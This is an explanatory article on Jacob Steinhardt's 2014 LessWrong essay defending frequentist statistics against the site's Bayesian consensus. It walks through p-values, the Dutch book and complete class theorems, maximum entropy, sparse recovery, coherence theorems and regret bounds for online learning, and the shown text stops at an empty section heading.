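# Jacob Steinhardt's "A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics" and the Bayesian consensus on LessWrong

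## The post and the Bayesian consensus it answered

*A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* is an essay that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, posted in February 2014 on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and artificial intelligence. In the old dispute over how to learn from data, Bayesians give each hypothesis a probability and revise it as data come in, while frequentists pick a procedure and ask how often, or how badly, it can go wrong. LessWrong leaned heavily Bayesian, largely because of the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded the site. Steinhardt had once been a convinced Bayesian, but by 2014 he thought that enthusiasts, most of them not statisticians, were overselling the approach. Newcomers might take its superiority as settled, though he believed most statisticians would defend frequentist methods. He responded by listing eleven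 "myths" and answering them one at a time.

### Priors, likelihoods and losses

Suppose a coin lands tails five times and then heads, and we are considering only two hypotheses: the coin is fair, or it is loaded to land tails 80% of the time. The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed data if that hypothesis is true. For the fair coin that is (1/2)⁶, about 0.016. For the loaded coin it is 0.8⁵ × 0.2, about 0.066. The data therefore favour the loaded coin by a factor of about 4.2.

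That is not yet a probability that the coin is loaded. To get one, a Bayesian needs a *prior*, the probability of each hypothesis before the data, and then applies Bayes' theorem:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Someone who started at even odds ends with a *posterior* probability of 81% that the coin is loaded. Someone who thought that one coin in ten is loaded ends at 32%. Both calculated correctly, and they disagree because they started with different *prior* probabilities. Professionals still argue about the use of priors. In Matloff and Harrell (2025), *Debate between N. Matloff and F. Harrell on Bayesian vs. frequentist Analysis*, Norm Matloff, on the frequentist side, accepted priors that the analyst literally knows but objected to priors based on what the analyst feels.

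Beliefs also have to lead to actions. A *loss* is the penalty for an action, given what turned out to be true, and a *decision rule* assigns an action to every possible set of observations. A Bayesian method picks the action with the lowest expected loss under the posterior. One common frequentist alternative, *minimax*, picks the rule with the smallest worst-case loss and needs no prior.

In a 2012 essay, Steinhardt used a small game to show how much the Bayesian and minimax criteria can differ. Somebody hides a number between 1 and 100, and the player, who gets no observations, may name a number or abstain. Abstaining scores 0, naming the hidden number scores −1, and naming any other number scores 1. A Bayesian with a uniform prior expects to score 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 by naming any number, and so names one. A minimax player abstains, because the worst case is −1 for naming any number and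 0 for abstaining.

Steinhardt deliberately left out randomizing, but allowing it changes the result considerably. A player who picks the number by rolling a fair hundred-sided die has an expected payoff of 0.98 whatever the hidden number is, so a minimax player with a die will play. Minimax also depends on which worlds are on the list. Adding a world in which every action ends in the same catastrophe makes all the actions tie.

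### Laws, not tools

In *Beautiful Probability* (2008), Yudkowsky described the Bayesian outlook as a search for laws, whereas older statisticians had collected tools. He compared exact Bayesian calculation, which is often impractical, to the Carnot engine, the ideal heat engine of thermodynamics. A Carnot engine can't be used in a car, but no real engine can beat its efficiency, and he thought an engineer who ignored thermodynamics because Carnot engines are impractical would be confused. Similarly, he held that an approximation to the Bayesian calculation works only to the extent that it comes close to the exact one.

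One of his examples was ordinary linear regression, which gives the same answer as a Bayesian calculation with Gaussian noise and a uniform prior over the coefficients. Another was regularized regression, which penalizes large coefficients and matches the same calculation with a Gaussian prior. To support the claim that the law is unique, he relied on theorems, including the Dutch book argument that anyone whose betting odds break the rules of probability will accept some combination of bets that is sure to lose.

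This position is hard to weaken with counterexamples. If a non-Bayesian method does well, a Bayesian can answer, as Yudkowsky did, that a Bayesian explanation exists but nobody has found it yet. But in *Frequentist Statistics are Frequently Subjective* (2009), he conceded that such methods may have a place when computing power is finite, and pointed to the Netflix Prize, which a huge ad hoc mixture of methods had won. He objected instead to frequentists calling Bayesians subjective.

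### What the experimenter meant to do

That charge of subjectivity is the most concrete part of the consensus, and Yudkowsky turned it around with the coin from above, an example he took from Steven Goodman. The usual frequentist summary of such data is a *p-value*: the probability, if the coin is fair, of a result at least as extreme as the actual one. By convention a p-value under 5% counts as "statistically significant". For five tails and then a head, the p-value depends on what the experimenter had planned:

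- If the plan was to flip six times and count tails, "at least as extreme" means five or six tails. Seven of the 64 possible sequences qualify, so p = 7/64, or 11%.
- If the plan was to flip until the first head, "at least as extreme" means at least five tails before it. That has probability (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, so p = 3%.

So the same six flips are significant under one plan and not under the other, although only the experimenter's intention differs. The likelihood ratio between the fair and the loaded coin is 4.2 under both plans. E. T. Jaynes, the physicist whose work Yudkowsky relied on most, had made the same complaint about two medical researchers who each report 70 cures in 100 patients. One had fixed the number of patients beforehand, and the other had meant to continue until the cure rate looked definitely better than 60%.

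The arithmetic is sound. In October 2023 a LessWrong member sat down to refute Yudkowsky's coin example, found that it was correct, and published the result as *Eliezer’s example on Bayesian statistics is wr… oops!*

Frequentists answer that a p-value describes a procedure. Someone who always uses the 5% cut-off will reject true null hypotheses at most one time in twenty, and the plan for stopping is part of the procedure, so changing the plan changes the error rate. Yudkowsky's own simulation supports this. His program flipped a fair coin up to 500 times, stopping as soon as p fell below 0.05, and wrongly concluded that the coin was biased in 30% of runs. He granted that the textbooks prescribe a different test for this plan, but worried that nobody can check what an experimenter intended. When the program instead waited for a likelihood ratio of 20 to 1 in favour of a coin with a 55% bias,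 it was wrong in 3.2% of runs.

A theorem underlies that second figure. If the coin is fair, the expected value of the likelihood ratio stays at 1 however long the flipping continues, so the chance of its *ever* reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. This bounds an error rate without using a prior, which makes it a frequentist guarantee for the statistic Bayesians favour. The two camps' demands therefore look less incompatible.

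Commenters on *Beautiful Probability* had a different worry about Jaynes's researchers. One imagined twenty teams that all plan to continue until the cure rate passes 60%. Nineteen never get there and never publish, so readers see only the lucky team's result. That is a fair description of journals, but it doesn't quite address Jaynes's point. The other teams' failure to publish is also data, and a Bayesian who knows about those teams has to count it, though readers usually don't know about them.

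### Dissent before 2014

Steinhardt was not the first to question the Bayesian consensus on LessWrong. In July 2009, a member writing as cousin_it posted *Bayesian Flame*, which cousin_it described as an attempt to start a flame war. An argument with another member had shaken cousin_it's belief that Bayes had simply won. According to cousin_it, frequentists offer coverage. If you estimate 100 unrelated quantities with 90% confidence intervals, in the long run 90 of the intervals will contain the true value, and you don't need a prior.

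If an instrument's readings have Gaussian error with standard deviation 1, the interval "reading ± 1.645" contains the true value 90% of the time, whatever that value is. A Bayesian whose prior is centred on 0, also with standard deviation 1, reports the narrower interval "half the reading ± 1.16". This interval also contains the true value 90% of the time when averaged over true values drawn from that prior, but only 25% of the time if the true value is 3.

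In brisk replies to cousin_it, Yudkowsky pointed out a mistake in the post's account of hypothesis testing. A test can limit the share of truthful claims that get rejected, but not the share of rejections that are wrong. If every claim is truthful, every rejection is an error. He also asked where frequentists get their perfect knowledge of the experimental set-up, and whether Bayesians might get their priors from the same source. In response, cousin_it said that this knowledge comes from the world, but that the world doesn't supply priors.

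Later that year, in *Frequentist Statistics are Frequently Subjective*, Yudkowsky criticized coverage itself. A program that returns a standard 95% interval in 95% of cases, and the interval from "Cheesecake" to "Cheddar" in the rest, is right at least 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time, so it meets a 90% guarantee. Yet anyone who receives "Cheesecake" to "Cheddar" knows that the guarantee is worthless in that case. Coverage is a property of the procedure, but the scientist wants to know about the one interval it produced. A Bayesian interval addresses that particular case, but using it requires trusting the prior.

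### From convert to contrarian

In the comments on the 2014 post, Steinhardt told Yudkowsky that he had started out believing that everything should have a Bayesian explanation. He said he had gradually abandoned that view as evidence accumulated that it was not the most productive way to look at things.

In his 2012 essay, an intermediate step, Steinhardt complained that the debate looked more like politics than scholarship, with opinions splitting by age and laboratory. He attributed part of the hostility to people conflating separate questions. He took three of these from Andrew Critch: whether to represent beliefs as probabilities, whether to interpret probabilities as beliefs rather than long-run frequencies, and which kind of algorithm suits a given problem. Steinhardt added a fourth, which techniques suit building an artificial intelligence. The first two questions are philosophical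 and may never be resolved, while the last two matter in practice and are often easier. He thought it a mistake to let one's philosophy decide the practical questions, since a Bayesian about belief might still end up using frequentist tools.

Steinhardt advised using Bayesian methods when there is a good prior and good average performance is enough, and frequentist methods when there is no good prior or a guarantee is needed. He credited Bayesians with a general way of building models, which he thought frequentists lacked. His objections to Bayesian methods were that priors for complex models are hard to choose, the calculations are demanding, and adversaries can exploit the methods. For example, a rock-paper-scissors player who models the opponent and always makes the best reply will lose every round to an opponent who can run the same model.

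Two years later the balance was gone, on purpose. Steinhardt announced that he was feeling contrarian and would argue one side only, since so much other writing argued the other. The eleven myths, in his order:

1. Bayesian methods are optimal.
2. They are optimal if one ignores the cost of computation.
3. Approximating Bayes takes care of that cost.
4. The prior hardly matters, because Bayesians can share likelihood ratios.
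5. Frequentist methods need a correct model, or data points that are independent and come from one distribution.
6. Frequentist methods can handle only simple models, with arbitrary limits on complexity.
7. Frequentist assumptions are hidden and Bayesian ones explicit.
8. Frequentist methods are fragile and Bayesian ones robust.
9. Frequentist methods are responsible for bad science.
10. Frequentist methods are unprincipled.
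11. Frequentist methods have no promising approach to inference with limited computing power.

Steinhardt told readers with time for only one myth to read the fifth, where he presents online learning, a way of predicting that assumes nothing about how the data arise.

One commenter found some of the myths hard to believe and asked who had ever held them. Steinhardt replied with quotations, including a sentence from the conclusion of his own 2012 essay and Yudkowsky's remark to cousin_it about perfect knowledge of experimental set-ups. People had therefore held such views, though Yudkowsky did not recognize his own views in Steinhardt's description. He asked who these "mysterious straw Bayesians" were that refused to use algorithms that work. He saw Bayes as the background theory and never as a toolbox.

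The word "frequentist" drew more objections. Steinhardt had admitted at the outset that he was using it for everything non-Bayesian, so it covered minimax estimation and statistical learning theory as well as the significance tests that most scientists know. One commenter called this the basic confusion of the whole discussion, because there are two theories of knowledge and many algorithms that don't fit neatly into either. Another didn't see how online learning was frequentist at all. Steinhardt agreed that the label was "very inaccurate" but kept it because he thought a strict Bayesian would probably reject all of these techniques. A later LessWrong dialogue, *On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma*, still uses the word this way. One speaker cites Steinhardt when calling bandit algorithms, which learn by trial which of several options gives the highest reward, a "glorious frequentist achievement".

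The complaint has some merit. Showing that online learning is good does not vindicate the p-value, and Steinhardt said in the thread that he was not especially interested in defending p-values. This matters most for Myth 9, which concerns ordinary frequentist statistics.

### Myth 9 and bad science

The charge was common well outside LessWrong. Irizarry (2014), in *I declare the Bayesian vs. Frequentist debate over for data scientists*, complained of a growing number of writings that blamed frequentist statistics for the reproducibility crisis, the failure of many published findings to hold up when others repeat the experiment.

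Steinhardt conceded that much bad science uses frequentist statistics, but said this is because nearly all science does. He blamed misuse of the tools and testing many hypotheses without correcting for their number. Bayesian methods might make misuse worse, since they often need more detailed modelling. A prior can in principle penalize a scientist for trying a hundred hypotheses, but only if all hundred are written down. In practice, scientists never write most of them down, or write them down and throw them away. He allowed that the habit of stating a prior might make people think harder about this problem, but doubted that it was the main factor.

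Yudkowsky answered in the thread that scientists should report likelihood ratios, for three reasons. First, a study that finds nothing would report a ratio favouring, say, no effect over a 5% effect, instead of a "negative result", which would make it conceptually easier to get rid of the bias towards publishing positive findings. Second, ratios from independent studies can be multiplied together: if two trials favour an effect by 4 to 1 and 3 to 1, and a third favours no effect by 6 to 1, the combined ratio is 2 to 1 in favour of the effect. Third, if even the best hypothesis predicts the pooled data much worse than it should, some of the experiments are faulty or took place under different conditions.

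The second reason is the strongest. He oversold the third by claiming that existing methods for pooling studies can't do anything like this. As a commenter pointed out, standard meta-analysis already includes checks for effects that differ too much from study to study.

The proposal also has a difficulty that the 5% example hides. "The coin is biased" covers many hypotheses, and the ratio depends on which bias is meant. For the six flips above, the ratio against the fair coin is 4.2 if the alternative is 80% tails, 1.4 if it is 55%, and 1.5 if one averages over all possible biases with equal weight, which is itself a choice of prior. Steinhardt had raised a version of this problem under Myth 4, where he noted that there would generally be infinitely many ratios to share. Yudkowsky's 2009 essay has a good reply, which is to publish the raw data so that anyone can compute the ratio they care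 about.

Steinhardt has the stronger argument on publication bias. An editor who finds null results dull can reject a likelihood ratio as easily as a p-value, and readers can't tell from the ratio that the scientist tried nineteen other analyses first. Yudkowsky's own remedies in *Frequentist Statistics are Frequently Subjective* went beyond changing the statistic. Besides simple likelihoods and a significance threshold of p < 0.0001, he wanted journals to require raw data and to accept papers before the experiment, with the choice of analysis already specified. Those last two remedies directly address the unrecorded hypotheses that Steinhardt blamed, and a frequentist could adopt both without using a prior.

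## Whether the optimality theorems favour Bayesian reasoning

Steinhardt assumed that people who believe the first two myths he lists, about the optimality of Bayesian methods, have the Dutch book argument or the complete class theorem in mind. People in the thread disagreed about what follows from these two results, but nobody disputed the mathematics.

### Sure losses

The Dutch book argument has four steps:

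1. A degree of belief fixes the price at which a person will buy or sell a bet. Someone who is 60% sure of rain will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and will sell one at the same price.
2. A person who accepts each of several bets will accept them all together.
3. If the degrees of belief break the rules of probability, some set of these bets loses money whatever happens. If they obey the rules, no set does.
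4. Beliefs that expose a person to a sure loss are defective.

Only step 3 is a theorem. Someone who is 60% sure of rain and also 60% sure of no rain would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't, and so would lose 20 cents whatever the weather. A companion argument shows that anyone who plans to revise beliefs by a rule other than Bayes' theorem also faces a sure loss.

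Steinhardt doubted that step 4 matters much, and preferred to spend his effort on matching reality rather than on being consistent. In *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* he imagined a trader at the firm Jane Street who is about to run a program that will make thousands of dollars. Someone insists on extra checks to ensure that no subset of the trades can lose money. The checks would slow the program down, and the trader could be writing the next one instead. A commenter thought that trading firms surely do run such checks, since a cycle of bad trades could ruin a promising program. Another replied that a program can be inconsistent about markets it has not entered, and can resolve the inconsistency before it enters them.

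The weather example gives Steinhardt some support. Suppose it rains on 60% of days, and a second forecaster always says 1% for rain and 99% for no rain. These beliefs are consistent, so no Dutch book is possible. But this forecaster will sell the rain ticket for 1 cent and lose 59 cents on average, compared with the inconsistent forecaster's 20 cents.

Yudkowsky, however, was arguing about which principle is right, not recommending a check. He replied that a method that inherently produces Dutch books can't be the right principle, because some of its answers must be wrong even with well-calibrated prior knowledge and unlimited computing power. He is right about the 60/60 forecaster, because at least one of the two numbers is too high and more computing won't help. But he assumes well-calibrated prior knowledge, which excludes the 1% forecaster, and bad priors were a large part of what worried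 Steinhardt.

Yudkowsky added that anyone who wanted to change his mind should start with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. The theorem sets four conditions on an agent's preferences between gambles. The agent can compare any two gambles (completeness). If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C (transitivity). Mixing two gambles with the same third one doesn't reverse its preference between them (independence). No outcome is so good or bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else (continuity). An agent meets all four conditions exactly when it acts as if it maximizes the expected value of some utility function.

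He liked this theorem because he thought a theory of belief has to guide action, and that confidence intervals fail to do so. Steinhardt answered that minimax guides action directly, since its output is a decision. He could have added that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem takes the probabilities as given, and a statistician without a prior doesn't have them, as a gambler at a roulette wheel does. Leonard Savage's later theorem does derive probabilities from an agent's preferences, but the 1% forecaster could satisfy its conditions too.

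### Four rules and two worlds

Abraham Wald's complete class theorem comes closer to the statistician's problem. It assumes a fixed list of possible worlds and a numerical loss for each action in each world. It compares decision rules, including randomized ones, by their average loss in each world over the data that world might produce. Under some technical conditions, every undominated rule is Bayesian for some prior, or a limit of such rules.

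Steinhardt originally wrote that every non-Bayesian method is strictly worse than some Bayesian one. A commenter pointed out that this is too strong, because a non-Bayesian method can tie with a Bayesian one in every world. Steinhardt corrected the wording to "at least as poorly".

A small example with two worlds shows what the theorem does and doesn't provide:

| Rule | Loss in world 1 | Loss in world 2 | Bayesian if the probability of world 1 is |
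|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0 | 10 | 0.7 or more |
| R2 | 10 | 0 | 0.3 or less |
| R3 | 3 | 3 | between 0.3 and 0.7 |
| R4 | 4 | 5 | (never) |

If world 1 has probability p, the expected losses are 10(1 − p) for R1, 10p for R2, 3 for R3 and 5 − p for R4. R3 dominates R4, so R4 is not optimal under any prior. The minimax choice is R3, whose worst-case loss is 3.

The theorem depends on allowing randomized rules. Suppose that only R1, R2 and a rule with losses (6, 6) were available. Neither R1 nor R2 dominates the new rule, yet no prior favours it, because its expected loss is always 6, while under any prior R1 or R2 has an expected loss of at most 5. If randomizing is allowed, choosing between R1 and R2 with a fair coin gives expected losses of (5, 5), so that randomized rule dominates the new one.

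Steinhardt's main objection was that the theorem doesn't show which Bayesian rule to use. In the table, R1, R2 and R3 all qualify. A dominated rule can also beat an undominated one in a particular world. In world 2, R4 loses 5 and R1 loses 10. A later LessWrong post, *Contra Yudkowsky’s Ideal Bayesian*, gives a more extreme case. A rule that ignores the data and always returns the same estimate can be undominated, because no other rule does better in the world where that estimate is exactly right.

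Steinhardt said that "every local optimum" is Bayesian, and that he would rather have something close to the global optimum. Some readers objected. One noted that "local" requires some idea of which rules are near each other, which the theorem doesn't provide. A global optimum is also a local optimum, so it would have to be Bayesian too. Steinhardt replied to another reader that "the globally optimal technique is Bayesian" is a different claim from "a Bayesian technique is globally optimal", since someone still has to choose among infinitely many priors.

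The objectors were right about Steinhardt's language. No rule beats R1 in world 1, but that does not make R1 the best rule in some neighbourhood. There is no global optimum either, since it would have to lose 0 in both worlds, and no rule does. Ranking R1, R2 and R3 requires a further criterion, such as a prior or a preference for the best worst case. That was Steinhardt's point, and the reader who criticized his language most thoroughly accepted it.

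Anyone using R4, however, can do better by switching to R3, without knowing which world is real. Yudkowsky said he understood this theorem least of the set, but that he would take Steinhardt's criticism seriously if the Bayesian rule's advantage were "unfair", like that of a plan to buy the winning lottery ticket. Dominance isn't unfair in this sense, because R3 does better in both worlds. R3 is easy to find in this table, but in a realistic problem the search for such a rule may take more computing power than anyone has.

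### Maximum entropy as a worst-case choice

Steinhardt thought that frequentists do offer a way to choose, and gave his main example under Myth 10. Suppose that all we know about a die is that its rolls average 4.5. We have to give a probability q(x) to each face x, and our loss is −log q(x) for the face that comes up. Which forecast has the smallest worst-case expected loss, over all dice with that average? It has the form

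q(x) = exp(λx) / Z

where λ is chosen to make the average 4.5 and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each face gets about 1.45 times the probability of the face before it, from 5% for a one to 35% for a six.

This forecast's loss is log Z − λx, so its expected loss is log Z − 4.5λ for *every* die that averages 4.5. Any other forecast does worse if the die follows q, because the true probabilities give the lowest expected log loss. So no other forecast has as good a worst case. Of all distributions with an average of 4.5, q also has the highest entropy, a measure of uncertainty.

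Steinhardt predicted that followers of Jaynes, who had championed maximum entropy, would claim this result for their camp. He answered in advance that Jaynes didn't invent maximum entropy, that frequentists use it too, and that he saw it as a game against nature, which Jaynes and physicists did not. The commenter EHeller questioned the last claim. If x is energy, the formula is the Boltzmann distribution of nineteenth-century physics, and Jaynes had also argued that maximizing entropy is the best one can do when one knows only such averages. EHeller agreed that physicists wouldn't think of it as a game, and two physicists Steinhardt asked had told him the idea was new to them. Steinhardt added a link to the exchange to his post.

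So the formula is neither exclusively Bayesian nor exclusively frequentist. The paper Steinhardt cited for it has "robust Bayesian decision theory" in its title. But the game does support his claim that a performance requirement can single out one distribution, where the complete class theorem leaves many. This works only if the average is known, and for a real die someone has to estimate the average from rolls.

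### A background theory or a toolbox

Yudkowsky thought much of this missed the point, because he was defending Bayes as a background theory, not as a toolbox. Myth 3, about approximating Bayes, is a good test of his claim that every method that works has a Bayesian explanation.

*A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* poses a challenge known as sparse recovery. The task is to find an unknown list u of a million numbers, all but 100 of which are zero. Nobody knows which 100 are nonzero, but their values come from a Gaussian distribution. There are 10,000 observations, each consisting of a known list x, also a million numbers long, and the sum of the products of its entries with the corresponding entries of u.

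Normally, 10,000 equations can't determine a million unknowns. If we knew which 100 entries were nonzero, solving for them would be easy, but there are about 10⁴⁴² possible sets of 100. The prior is fully specified and the observations contain no noise, so a Bayesian with unlimited computing power could check every set, but no real computer could.

The practical solution is to find, among all the lists that fit the observations, the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. As a commenter explained, this is a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve efficiently. Minimizing the sum of absolute values tends to produce zeros. With two unknowns and the single equation u₁ + 2u₂ = 2, for example, the smallest sum of absolute values is at (0, 1), whereas the smallest sum of squares is at (0.4, 0.8), which has no zeros. One equation isn't enough to guarantee that the sparse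 answer is the true one. But if the entries of x are random and Gaussian, the method almost certainly recovers u once the number of observations is well above the number of nonzero entries times the logarithm of the length of the list, which is about 1,400 here.

Yudkowsky tried to work through the problem and read that the exact version may be NP-hard, in which case probably no method can solve every instance quickly. Steinhardt replied that random lists almost certainly have the property that makes the method exact. Yudkowsky answered that many NP-hard problems are easy on randomly generated cases. These statements are compatible, since NP-hardness concerns the worst case and Steinhardt's guarantee concerns typical ones. Steinhardt's post had not said how the lists x arise, which is probably why they misunderstood each other.

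Another commenter suggested that the method was Bayesian, because minimizing absolute values gives the most probable u under a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero. Steinhardt objected that this prior gives no probability to lists that contain exact zeros. A list drawn from it would have a million nonzero entries, so the posterior's most probable point looks nothing like the rest of the posterior. The commenter conceded that the prior was too "soft" and suggested one that puts some probability on exactly zero. That prior describes the problem much better, but using it probably brings back the enormous search.

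Professional Bayesians have made similar objections. A statistician who writes on LessWrong as vae quoted the leading Bayesian Andrew Gelman on the lasso, a version of this method for noisy data. Gelman saw some value in linking the lasso to a prior but denied that the link makes it Bayesian, because some of its useful properties come from using the single most probable point instead of the full posterior.

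Yudkowsky's main response was that none of this counts against Bayes as a theory of knowledge, because both sides agree that the unlimited Bayesian calculation would succeed. He wanted to see a case in which Bayes gives the wrong answer even with unlimited computing power and good prior knowledge. Sparse recovery isn't such a case, but it does count against Myth 3, since the fast method didn't come from approximating the right posterior. It also weakens the claim that every success has a Bayesian *explanation*. The exact calculation identifies the correct answer, but the fast method finds it for a geometric reason that involves no prior over u.

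Yudkowsky's view faces a different problem if nobody can write down the Bayesian calculation. One commenter, asked for an algorithm with no Bayesian explanation, offered FCI, which tests which variables are statistically independent and uses the results to infer possible causal relations. Suppose there are four continuous variables, A, B, C and D. One hypothesis is that A is independent of B, and C of D, with no other independences. The other is that there are no independences. A frequentist can test for independence without assuming a particular shape for the distribution, but a Bayesian needs the likelihood of the first hypothesis. The commenter didn't know how to write that likelihood down, or know of anyone who did.

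A Bayesian reader sketched an answer for variables with only two values. There are then 16 possible outcomes, and the first hypothesis restricts their probabilities with two equations. One can put a prior on the probabilities that satisfy both equations and update it, though the calculation would be "painful". For continuous variables, the reader proposed sorting the values into bins. The FCI proponent objected that binning changes the problem, but also had no good way for a frequentist to test both independences at once without using the likelihood. The exchange supports at most the proponent's original claim, which was that a Bayesian explanation was unknown and would probably not be illuminating.

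*The trouble with Bayes (draft)*, by a former "hardcore Bayesian", argues that the prior can cause trouble even when the likelihood is easy to write down. In its example, 80 of 100 randomly sampled patients survive, and almost anyone would estimate the survival rate at about 80%. But suppose, to simplify the example, that there are a million equally common types of patient, and that the prior treats each type's survival rate as a separate number, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. This prior makes it almost certain that the average rate is very close to 50%. A hundred patients provide information about at most a hundred types, so the estimate only moves to about 50.001%. Adding an unknown overall rate to the prior fixes this, but the same problem can return for the survival rate within any subgroup that somebody later asks about. The former Bayesian came to doubt that anyone could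 construct a single prior that gives sensible answers to all such questions.

### Cox's theorem and the later debate

Yudkowsky's list of results that Steinhardt would have to refute included Cox's theorem, an attempt to derive probability without mentioning bets. Cox assumed that the plausibility of "not V" depends only on the plausibility of V, and that the plausibility of "V and W" depends only on the plausibility of V and the plausibility of W given V. With some smoothness conditions, he concluded that any such system is ordinary probability on a different scale.

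A commenter replied with a link to *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (Halpern 2011), by a computer scientist at Cornell. Let F be the function that combines two plausibilities. Cox's proof needs F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z) for all numbers x, y and z, but his argument establishes this only for triples that actually occur as plausibilities in the right combination, and a finite world has finitely many of these. Halpern built a world of 12 points whose plausibilities are ordinary probabilities, except for a tiny shift δ in a few of them. Combining 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 gives (3 − δ)/19 in one order and 3/19 in the other. Ordinary probabilities would give 3/19 in both orders. A change of scale can't make unequal results equal, so none can turn this system into probability.

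The counterexample does limited damage, because one can repair the proof by assuming that the available plausibilities come arbitrarily close to every combination of values, which requires an infinite world. In a follow-up, *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, Halpern credited Paul Snow with pointing out that Cox had realized he needed to assume the equation for all x, y and z. The counterexample is also so close to ordinary probability that nobody would want to use it instead. But it does show that Cox's simple assumptions don't force someone reasoning about a die to use probability.

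Thornley (2023) made a broader attack in *There are no coherence theorems*. People who worry about advanced AI often cite theorems as showing that any agent that doesn't maximize expected utility will sometimes choose a strategy that is worse than another by its own standards. Thornley examined the theorems usually cited and found that none proves this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Cox theorems are not about such strategies. Dutch book arguments constrain beliefs but not preferences, and the complete class theorem assumes that the agent can rank all outcomes.

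Thornley doubted this last assumption, completeness. Someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none after somebody adds a dollar to the egg. The standard objection is that such a person could swap the egg and the dollar for the album, then the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar poorer. But they can avoid this by following a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down.

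Some critics replied that the title relies on too narrow a definition. On a looser definition, a coherence theorem is any result showing that an agent must be consistent in some particular way if it avoids some particular kind of self-defeating behaviour, and several of the theorems qualify. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, johnswentworth (2024) proposed a small theorem of this kind for a world without chance, in which only the final state matters. The objection to completeness probably matters less for statistics than for agents in general. The table of four rules already relied on the assumption that one number could measure each loss, which is reasonable for estimation errors but less so for eggs and albums.

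*Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* calls the complete class theorem the best argument Bayesians have, but notes that it doesn't require the prior to summarize anyone's knowledge, so a statistician can choose a prior purely because the resulting rule performs well. The post also challenges Yudkowsky's example of linear regression. Ordinary regression estimates are unbiased, meaning they are right on average over repeated data, whereas a genuine prior always pulls estimates towards itself. The uniform prior that exactly reproduces the ordinary estimates isn't a probability distribution, because it spreads equal weight over an infinite range.

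A Bayesian commenter replied that a very wide prior would be enough. The arithmetic supports this. If the prior's standard deviation is 1,000 times that of the estimate's error, the prior shifts the estimate by about one part in a million. The theorem's phrase "or a limit of such rules" covers this case. The commenter also defended Bayes as a way to narrow the search for an estimator, since almost any function of the data can count as a frequentist estimator.

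Daniel and Adrià nearly agreed in *On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma*, a 2023 dialogue. Daniel, the more Bayesian of the two, drafted a joint statement, which Adrià endorsed, that Bayesianism strictly applies only when computation is unlimited and that frequentism has the virtue of describing algorithms people can run. But Daniel still thought Bayesianism was the best one can do without limits on computation, proof or self-knowledge. Adrià disagreed because he thought some reasonable states of belief are not probability distributions.

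Radford Neal, a statistician known for his work on Bayesian neural networks, gave a more practical defence in the comments. He finds Bayesian methods better than the alternatives for many small and medium-sized problems, though not for large language models, where the calculations are too hard. In his account, a Bayesian picks a prior, computes the posterior, checks whether the results make sense, and revises the prior or the computation if they don't. For example, when very wide neural networks with one common kind of prior turned out to learn no hidden features of their input, Neal's remedy was to change the prior.

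## What regret bounds guarantee

Neal's approach depends on somebody noticing when the results make no sense. Online learning, which Steinhardt presented under Myth 5, has a guarantee that holds whatever process produces the data.

### A billion advisers

In *online learning*, a learner predicts cases one at a time and sees each answer before making the next prediction. The learner assumes nothing about how the cases are related, so they may be independent, correlated, or chosen by an adversary. The running example in *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* is a bettor who knows nothing about horses but can watch n other people bet before each race. These people are the *experts*, a term for any fixed source of predictions, however bad.

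If none of them knows anything about horses either, no method can promise good bets. Steinhardt therefore asked for low *regret*, which is the learner's loss minus the loss of the best single expert in hindsight, averaged over the T races:

regret = (1/T) × [ Σₜ (learner's loss in race t) − minᵢ Σₜ (expert i's loss in race t) ]

The comparison is with one expert for the whole period, not with whoever happened to be right in each race. If every loss lies between 0 and 1, an algorithm known as *multiplicative weights* keeps regret low:

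1. Give every expert a weight of 1.
2. Before each race, pick an expert at random, with probability proportional to weight, and copy that expert's bet.
3. After the race, multiply each expert's weight by e^(−η × loss), where the step size η is a positive number.
4. Go back to step 2 for the next race.

Suppose a wrong bet has a loss of 1 and a right one a loss of 0, and η = ln 2, so each wrong bet halves an expert's weight. There are three experts, and only the first is right about the first race. The weights become 1, ½ and ½, so in the second race the learner copies the three experts with probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%. Only the third expert is right about the second race, so the weights become ½, ¼ and ½, and the probabilities become 40%, 20% and 40%.

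With a suitable step size, the learner's expected regret is at most

√(ln n / 2T)

The proof tracks the experts' total weight, which starts at n. Let L be the learner's total expected loss and L* the best expert's total loss.

- At the end, the total weight is at least the best expert's own weight, e^(−ηL*).
- In a race where the learner's expected loss is ℓ, the total weight shrinks to at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8) times its previous value. This is Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for quantities between 0 and 1. After T races the total weight is therefore at most n × e^(−ηL + η²T/8).

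Putting the two together and taking logarithms gives

L − L* ≤ (ln n)/η + ηT/8

The first term accounts for the loss from finding the best expert, and the second for the loss from reacting to luck in individual races. Setting η = √(8 ln n / T) makes the two terms equal. The right-hand side is then √(T ln n / 2), and dividing by T gives the bound.

The bound depends on the number of experts only through its logarithm. For a billion experts, ln n is about 20.7, so regret falls to 0.1 after about 1,040 races and to 0.01 after about 104,000. Going from a billion experts to a trillion raises both race counts by only a third. Steinhardt promised results "after a relatively small number of races", which is fair for 1,040 races but less so for 104,000, which would take 28 years at ten races a day.

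The guarantee is only relative to the best expert. If that expert picks the winner in 30% of races, the learner is guaranteed to pick at least about 29% of winners over 104,000 races. If all billion experts lose every race, the learner does too, and its regret is zero.

### What the choice of experts assumes

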